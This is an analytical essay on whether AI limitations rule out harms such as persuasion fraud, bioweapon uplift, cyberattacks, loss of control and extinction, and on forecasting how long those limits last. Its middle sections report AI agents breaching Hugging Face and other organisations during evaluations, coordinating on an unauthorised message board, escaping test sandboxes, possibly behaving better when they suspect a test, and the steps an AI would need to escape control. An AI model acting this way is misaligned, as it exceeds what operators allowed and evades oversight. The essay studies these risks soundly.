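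AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how persuasive it was. True and false claims persuaded people about equally, and participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up. AI's tendency to state falsehoods therefore does little to limit this harm, at least when the audience does not check the claims.

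In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 percent of the bonus, and AI increased them by 21.3 percent, both compared with a conversation about something else.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations. Unlike most targets of propaganda, the participants had also agreed to talk at length with a stranger for pay.

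The results are strong evidence that AI can persuade people well enough for fraud that needs only a single payment, because the victim does not have to believe the story for long. They are much weaker evidence that AI could control a population's opinions for years, or win over a suspicious engineer whose job is to oversee it. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

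### Biology with and without training

In biology, how much a model knows can differ widely from how useful it is. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer, researchers tested whether similar models could help novices do the physical work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with little laboratory experience spend eight weeks in a real laboratory, working on harmless stand-ins for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the best models of the time with their safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76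 without (6.6 percent).

The result counts against a large effect, but the trial was too small to exclude a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. Fewer people succeeded than planned, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers combined all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the procedures before they got stuck.

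Sceptics would expect two of the obstacles. Models often gave wrong sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and novices could not easily recognise the mistakes. Much of the remaining difficulty was in manual skill and observation, such as keeping cells free of contamination, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which would stop some would-be attackers. But the models it tested are now more than a year old, and people have become more practised at using such tools.

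Models help far more with work done entirely on a computer. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), describes an experiment with computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares this result with two trials from 2024 that found no significant benefit and a later one in which Claude Opus 4 multiplied performance by 2.53 and the smaller Sonnet 4 by 1.70. The trials used different tasks, so the increase does not reliably measure progress.

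Some developers ask only whether a release would add to existing risks. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus using either the company's own model, Beam, or Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. An expert graded the plans against 14 requirements, and nobody tested them in a laboratory. Such a comparison can show that a model adds little to what is already available, but not that either model is safe. If every developer used the last release as the baseline, the total risk could grow through small steps that each looked acceptable.

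Novices may be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology could benefit more, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. In a reported case involving trained users, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

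Anthropic has tested expert teams on difficult stand-in problems. The blogger thezvi quotes the results for Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In a scenario involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought that without the model they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited only loosely relevant literature.

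Anthropic concludes that the model still falls short of CB-2. thezvi agrees, but complains that the company has not said clearly what result would have crossed the threshold. The argument from inability now rests on the model's poor scientific judgement, because lack of knowledge no longer limits it much. The time savings are graders' estimates and do not come from a comparison with teams who worked without the model.

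Danger does not increase in proportion to a model's ability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold benefit for novices. This would follow, for example, if novices accounted for a quarter of the present risk and only their share grew (0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2). An attacker also needs materials, money and the will to kill, which a better model does not supply.

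### Breaking into computers

Developers have largely stopped arguing that their models are safe because they are unable to carry out cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Only seven months earlier, it had treated a launch as High, the level below, for the first time. OpenAI now relies on safeguards, including refusals in the public version and limits on who can use the model's full abilities.

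The designation is a company's judgement about its own threshold, not a count of successful attacks. Searches for software flaws give more direct evidence. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in one of Anthropic's tests, though it may have read about some of them because they were already public. The model also finds new flaws. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in scans for vulnerabilities, even though the bugs left by earlier models were fewer and subtler.

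Mozilla used this ability to repair its browser, and a criminal could use it to break in. Which of them gains more depends on how quickly people install the repairs. An attacker must also choose a target, avoid detection and profit from the attack, but weak causal reasoning and frequent errors matter less in software, where a model can try repeatedly and get quick feedback. Anthropic reported in its system card for Opus 5.5 that it saw no sign the model could develop new kinds of attack. The model might still carry out successful attacks, because most victims are vulnerable to the old kinds.

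### When agents exceeded their instructions

The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, but it provides evidence from outside the tests. METR's August 2026 investigation found that OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) gives OpenAI's own account. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack of 11 to 13 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably carried it out.

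The incident shows that agents can coordinate, get into a real company's systems and pursue an aim that their operators did not choose. The delay in noticing also matters, because people cannot interrupt something they have not noticed. But the agents were in a cyber evaluation, so the people running it wanted them to try to break into something. Newport may also be right that OpenAI's negligence explains the incident. OpenAI contained the agents once it understood what had happened, so this was not strict loss of control on the scale that Uuk and colleagues report.

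There were other such incidents. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

Since then, Anthropic's models have become less likely to leave a test environment. The company tried more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program's actions inside it. In most of them, the model could complete its task only by escaping. Help Net Security gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

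| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The newest Mythos model is better at cybersecurity than its predecessors, so the fall in escapes must come from a change in what the model tends to do. That is welcome, but it supports the argument that the model will behave well, not that it is unable to cause harm. The model still escaped in 3.1 percent of 1,800 scenarios, or about 56 times, and some of the improvement may be because it assigns a higher probability to being in a test.

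### Loss of control and extinction

To escape human control permanently, an AI would have to do several things that the Hugging Face agents did not. It would have to keep running after people noticed it, probably by copying its weights to computers they did not control. A large model needs suitable chips and a great deal of electricity, so the AI would also have to rent, steal or hide that computing power for as long as it ran. An error at any stage might reveal it to people who were already looking for it. These are separate abilities, and breaking into a network demonstrates only one of them.

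The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged, on evidence from before that year's incidents, that systems could not yet combine the necessary abilities. Anthropic still rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. The limitations in its August report show that this conclusion depends partly on how well the company can detect covert skills, and a model with such skills would be the hardest to assess.

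AI research is a special case because a system that could do it might remove its own limits. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic says that the model is far from able to replace its research staff, and that its internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. According to thezvi, METR estimated in November that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps as much as 3 times. He argues that Anthropic therefore cannot be confident that Mythos 5.2 falls below the threshold. His objection is reasonable because METR's estimate does not rule out a doubling, although it was for a different internal model.

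Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at 26 percent in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, with its own models doing the rating. This share is hard to convert into speed. If AI takes over a share a of the work and does it instantly, while people do the rest as before, the whole job speeds up by at most

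1 ÷ (1 − a)

If a is 26 percent, the limit is about 1.35. If METR's estimate is right, and the share of work roughly matches the share of time, much of the acceleration must come from AI's help with work that people still lead. People would then still limit the pace, which gives them some control over the process even as it speeds up.

Of these harms, human extinction would require AI to gain the most new abilities. In their Noema essay, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) point out that species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, hunting them, or changing their environment. They argue that AI cannot do any of these on its own. People provide its electricity, chips and buildings, so it would need fully automated mining, shipping and manufacturing before it could do without human help. AI could kill a great many people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction,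 but governments would first have to build such weapons and give it control of them.

Richards and colleagues add that a superintelligence would presumably recognise its dependence on people and preserve them. That gives it a reason not to kill them too early, but only until factories can run without people, as they do in *AI 2027*. Dependence also does not prevent disempowerment, just as a farmer depends on cattle without giving them any say in how the farm is run. A flawed program in a nuclear launch system could kill millions without recognising anything, though this would still fall well short of extinction. Richards and colleagues consider such an accident more likely with an unintelligent system than with a superintelligent one.

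Published arguments for extinction often leave these steps out. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, and little attention to infrastructure, politics or the companies that control the technology. Their search ended in September 2024 and excluded blogs and technical reports, where developers publish most of their test results. A weak literature is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of extinction, but only tests of the abilities can provide evidence that machines lack them.

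The table below shows how the limits that sceptics cite affect each harm. The third column covers only weak causal reasoning and unreliability, because determinism prevents none of these harms.

| Harm | Ability it needs | Do weak causal reasoning or unreliability remove it? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty automated decisions | Almost none, if people act on the output | No, they cause it | The X-ray model that relied on hospital watermarks |
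| Accumulated damage leading to collapse | No single ability, but damage must outpace repair | No, they add to the damage | Kasirzadeh's argument; nobody has tested the whole route |
| Short-term persuasion and fraud | Fast, fluent argument | No, because false claims also persuade | The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues |
| A novice making a known biological weapon | Accurate guidance that a novice can follow by hand | Unreliability makes it harder | The trial by Hong and colleagues, with mid-2025 models |
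| Experts making a new biological weapon | Sound scientific judgement | Both make it harder, but experts can correct some errors | Anthropic's assessments and the exercises that thezvi quotes |
| Cyberattacks | Finding and exploiting flaws | No, because attackers can test and retry | OpenAI's Critical designation and the results in Help Net Security |
| Unsanctioned action by agents | Getting around obstacles, with network access | No | The attack on Hugging Face |
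| Strict loss of control | Hiding, copying itself and keeping computing power against opposition | Both make it harder, and neither rules it out | No known case; the 2026 incidents show some early steps |
| Extinction | Means of killing people everywhere, and of defeating any rescue | Both make a deliberate plan harder, and neither rules out an accident or misuse | Arguments only, including those of Richards and colleagues |

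## How forecasts are used to judge whether a limit will last

The fourth premise of a bound argument is that the limit will last through the period in question, so anyone who makes such an argument is making a forecast, even if they describe only today's AI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from an American policy institute, found "not a shred of evidence" in July 2025 that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. It concluded that there was still plenty of time to make advanced AI safe. The first claim may have been fair at the time, but the second is about the years that followed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company's agents were completing 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

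To judge how long a limit will last, people check how earlier claims turned out, extend a measured trend, or ask experts.

### How earlier claims turned out

In 2022 Marcus noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at very simple arithmetic problems, such as saying how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander recalls in his letter to Pinker that he expected larger models to stop making such mistakes, while Pinker guessed they would not. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could add two and one. That year Pinker pointed out that models still failed to infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

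Alexander deserves some credit for predicting this in advance, but one question is a poor measure of progress. Benchmarks provide dated scores on many questions. Three of them were very difficult for AI when they appeared:

- ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one.
- ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them.
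- FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI maintains.

| Benchmark | Best score near launch | Later score | Differences in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Under 10%, March 2025 | 84.6%, Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | Entrants spend very different amounts of computing power on each puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The two later scores come from different harnesses |
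| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 50 problems at first, 43 after corrections |

A harness is the program that shows a model the state of the game and passes on its moves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness adapted to OpenAI's technology and 62.7 percent with the standard one. The reader of Newport's post who said that AI had completely solved the test was relying on the higher score. The lower score is better for comparing models because every developer can use the standard harness, but the higher score matters more for a bound argument because premise 2 is about everything the whole system can do. ARC Prize, which runs the test, adds that the test's closed, deterministic puzzles do not capture the complexity of the real world.

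Epoch corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, after finding errors in 42 percent of all its problems. Those errors may have made the early scores too low, but they cannot explain most of the rise. An early score of 5 percent on the original 50 problems means two or three solved. Even if 21 of those 50 (42 percent) were faulty and no model got credit for any of them, the best model would have solved only about a tenth of the other 29. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the later score up to 98 percent and describes the test as saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish better models from worse ones.

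### Are the failed claims a fair sample?

These examples, in which limits rarely lasted more than a year or two, are not a random sample of the limits on AI. Benchmark designers look for problems that current models fail and that a computer can mark. Automatic marking also lets developers use similar problems for reinforcement learning, so the limits that benchmarks measure are among the easiest to overcome.

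Writers also prefer to retell mistaken forecasts. Suppose sceptics make 100 claims about what AI will not do in the next three years, and 40 turn out false. If commentators discuss 30 of the false claims and 5 of the true ones, readers will see a failure rate of 86 percent when the real rate is 40 percent.

Predictions that limits would be overcome have also failed. In 1993 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but they did not have it by 2023.

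Some limits have held through 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses a new set of tasks that METR released in November to test abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

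The success rate of OpenAI's agents also varies greatly with the kind of work. They succeed 79 percent of the time when monitoring a training run, 35 percent when launching one, and 25 percent when writing the software that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents still have trouble with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work they appear to have finished can contain serious mistakes.

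Brookings anticipated part of this pattern in a July 2025 commentary. It noted that recent gains were limited to science, mathematics, logic and coding, where developers can tell which answers are right. Coding suits reinforcement learning because a program passes or fails its tests within seconds, whereas a choice of research topic may take years to prove good or bad. This is a reason to expect poor judgement to last longer than poor arithmetic did.

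Ease of checking does not explain everything, however. OpenAI's agents succeed at 69 percent of communication tasks and 58 percent of analysis, but only 43 percent of work on research infrastructure, which should be easier to check. Perhaps researchers are quicker to accept a readable message than a piece of software. Weaknesses can also return after they seem to have been fixed. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted.

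The record is therefore strong evidence against inferring from a low score alone that a limit will last for years. It is less informative about limits with a good explanation, such as the lack of any quick way to tell success from failure.

### Extending METR's trend

If an ability grows steadily, one can estimate when it will reach a given level. With a current horizon h, a target H and a doubling time d, the wait is

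t = d × log₂(H ÷ h)

METR put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in spring 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings. If the horizon doubled every four months, models would reach a one-month horizon in about 14 months, around May 2027. If it doubled every seven months, they would take about 24 months, until spring 2028.

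The estimates of the doubling time differ mainly because they cover different years:

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Wait from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first estimate, March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 24 months |
| METR, January 2026, all models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 22 months |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 15 months |
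| Several later estimates | About 4 months | 8 times | 14 months |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 10 months |

The estimate of 89 days is probably a little too short. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

METR warns on its time-horizons page that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To fit a curve to a model's results, METR needs tasks the model often fails as well as tasks it usually completes. But according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. A model that completes nearly all of them could have a horizon of 20 hours or 100, and the estimate would depend on the few longest tasks. The tasks METR added in November include much longer ones, and Newsroom America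 reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially on them.

The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of people who completed a task, ignoring those who gave up. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler recalculated the results with this and other uncertainties included. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and an error as large as the usual difference between two people's times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

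An error by a factor of 2.3 in the starting point would matter less than the choice of doubling time. If the true horizon in spring 2026 was 37 hours instead of 16, models whose horizon doubles every four months would reach a working month in about 9 months, and if it was 7 hours, in about 18. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time.

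METR fits an exponential curve because it matches the record much better than a straight line does, and because growth has shown no sign of slowing. But an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, also looks exponential at first. METR notes that when only this first part is available, tiny differences in the data can imply completely different ceilings. The trend is therefore good evidence of recent growth but almost no evidence of when that growth will stop.

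The horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR uses mostly software tasks with clear goals that a program can check, and it times people who are new to the task rather than employees who know the project. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a month-long horizon in software would not mean that AI could run a month-long political campaign. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in their own use of horizons to predict when AI will take over programming (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, August 2026). Nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to do that, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

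### Evidence for slower progress

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with the work that AI companies give their own agents. Using figures that Google and OpenAI released, he calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for impossible or ambiguous requests. He estimates that projections from METR's benchmark are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI. Part of the difference is that experts on a project work faster than newcomers, but he says this explains at most a factor of ten.

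If the gap between the benchmark and real work stayed constant, the trend would continue in real work after a delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, real work would lag behind the benchmark by about 20 months. Naam argues, however, that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

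OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks suggest faster growth. In March its agents completed 23 percent of tasks that take two to four hours. By October they completed 35 percent of tasks that take four to eight hours. Because they did better on tasks twice as long, the horizon at a 23 percent success rate more than doubled in seven months. Both findings could be right if agents are quickly becoming able to attempt long tasks but only slowly becoming dependable. The comparison between March and October is rough, because researchers probably give agents different tasks as the agents improve.

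*METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January update, expected growth on the benchmark to slow in 2026 or 2027. It puts recent growth at about ten times a year, compared with three times before 2024, and attributes the faster pace partly to reinforcement learning. The post expected a slowdown because a company that uses 1 percent of its computing power for this kind of training can use ten times as much without buying more chips, but a company that already uses 50 percent can only double it.

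Progress at Anthropic appears to have sped up instead. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic combines many test results into a single index, which rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration comes from this change. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

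METR guesses that about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026 came from the use of AI in research. That guess is hard to check because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that the earlier growth may have been unusually slow. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that increased spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is clear only when one includes models that Anthropic has not released.

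If AI is speeding up AI research, a forecast that assumes a constant doubling time would underestimate the pace of progress. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next twelve months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

### What the experts were asked

Expert surveys often seem to contradict each other because they ask about different things. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, asked researchers about a method, while the research project AI Impacts asked thousands of them about dates. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of experts, as well as superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project combined several models with their own judgement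 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Who answered | What they forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 475 AI researchers, AAAI report, March 2025 | Whether "scaling up current AI approaches" will produce general intelligence | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| 2,778 AI researchers, AI Impacts, 2023 | When machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2047 |
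| The same survey | When machines could fully take over every occupation | Even chance by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | When most of the panel will agree that AI outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median year 2050 |
| About 1,800 people on Metaculus, July 2026 | When one system will pass several tests, including a conversation test and a video game | August 2028 |
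| About 1,900 people on Metaculus, July 2026 | When one system will pass harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | When a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 |

Brookings uses the AAAI result to argue that general intelligence is not close, but the question was about a particular method and gave no date. An engineer in 1935 could rightly have doubted that bigger propellers would ever push an aircraft through the sound barrier, yet a rocket engine did it twelve years later. Similarly, a researcher might give scaling alone a 10 percent chance of producing general intelligence and still think some new method will probably do so within fifteen years. Brookings mentions several candidates, including symbolic reasoning and learning from direct interaction with the world.

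It is also unclear what counts as scaling up current approaches. The systems of late 2026 use far more reinforcement learning than those of early 2025, and they write notes and run programs. Some of the 475 researchers would call these changes scaling, and others would call them a new method. The 76 percent figure is the proportion of researchers who held an opinion, not the probability that the opinion is right.

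The AI Impacts survey shows how much the wording matters. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Yet the dates researchers gave for these two milestones were 69 years apart. Their date for tasks had also moved from 2060 to 2047 since a similar survey a year earlier. These dates are better evidence of the researchers' uncertainty than of when machines will reach either milestone.

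The Forecasting Research Institute's median year applies only if general AI arrives before 2100. If the chance of that is 80 percent, and half of that chance falls before 2050, then the chance of arrival by 2050 is roughly 40 percent. The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its survey and the Metaculus forecasts in the table both came before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

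That assessment had a large effect on AI Futures. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80 percent of the increase comes from AI, then AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times as fast. In August, the fastest of the group's forecasts had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4 percent. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as saying that he moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

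A result this unlikely under the model is a reason to revise the forecast, but also to distrust the model and check the measurement. Lifland and colleagues tried several other methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because most rely on data from Anthropic and several rely on METR's estimate. If that estimate is too high, the methods that use it will all be wrong in the same direction. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development down.

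Even if AI soon automates AI research, progress may not then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats these as separate claims. METR's findings made him considerably more confident that the automation will happen soon, but only moderately more confident in the acceleration to superintelligence. Testing research ideas takes computing power, and a shortage of it could still slow progress later, however many AI researchers a company runs. A limit that keeps AI from doing research alone could therefore end some years before one that keeps it from surpassing all human thinkers.

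### From the life of a limit to the size of a risk

A forecast about a limit is not yet a forecast about a harm. Let F mean that the limit falls within the period in question, and S that the harmful scenario happens. The law of total probability combines the two possible cases:

P(S) = P(F) × P(S | F) + (1 − P(F)) × P(S | not F)

Suppose the limit has a 30 percent chance of falling. If it falls, the scenario has a 10 percent chance of happening, and if it lasts, the chance is 0.5 percent, because the scenario might come about by a route that does not require the missing ability. The total is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.005, or 3.35 percent. These numbers are only an illustration. Changing one of them at a time shows how much each matters:

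| Input | Total if halved | Total if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the limit falls (30%) | 1.93% | 6.20% |
| Chance of the scenario if it falls (10%) | 1.85% | 6.35% |
| Chance of the scenario if it lasts (0.5%) | 3.18% | 3.70% |

The first two inputs matter about equally when each changes by the same proportion, but opinions can differ much more on what would follow if the limit fell than on whether it will fall. If one expert gives the limit a 10 percent chance of falling and another gives it 90 percent, the total ranges from 1.45 to 9.05 percent, a factor of about six. Someone who accepts Pinker's argument about the slowness of experiments might give the scenario a 1 percent chance even if the limit fell, while someone who expects an uncontrollable superintelligence might say 50 percent. If both gave the limit a 30 percent chance of falling, their totals would be 0.65 and 15.35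 percent, a factor of about 24. Benchmarks, time horizons and surveys about general AI provide hardly any evidence about how likely the scenario would be if the limit fell.

Averaging the experts' inputs separately can also give the wrong answer, because people who expect AI to improve quickly often expect it to be more dangerous. Suppose one forecaster gives the limit a 90 percent chance of being overcome and the scenario a 20 percent chance if that happens, while another gives 10 percent and 2 percent. Both give the scenario a 0.5 percent chance if the limit lasts. Their overall probabilities for the scenario are 18.05 and 0.65 percent, which average 9.35 percent. Averaging their inputs before applying the formula gives 5.75 percent.

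For some harms the forecast makes no difference. A faulty program can reject job applicants without any ability that AI lacks, so the chance of that harm is the same whether or not the limit falls, and P(F) drops out of the formula. For a takeover that would be impossible without the missing ability, P(S | not F) is zero and the total is P(F) × P(S | F).

The smallest input becomes important when a limit seems secure. If the limit in the first example had only a 5 percent chance of falling, the total would be just under 1 percent, with almost half coming from the case where the limit lasts. A sceptic confident in the limit would then have as much reason to examine the routes that avoid it as to keep forecasting when it will fall.
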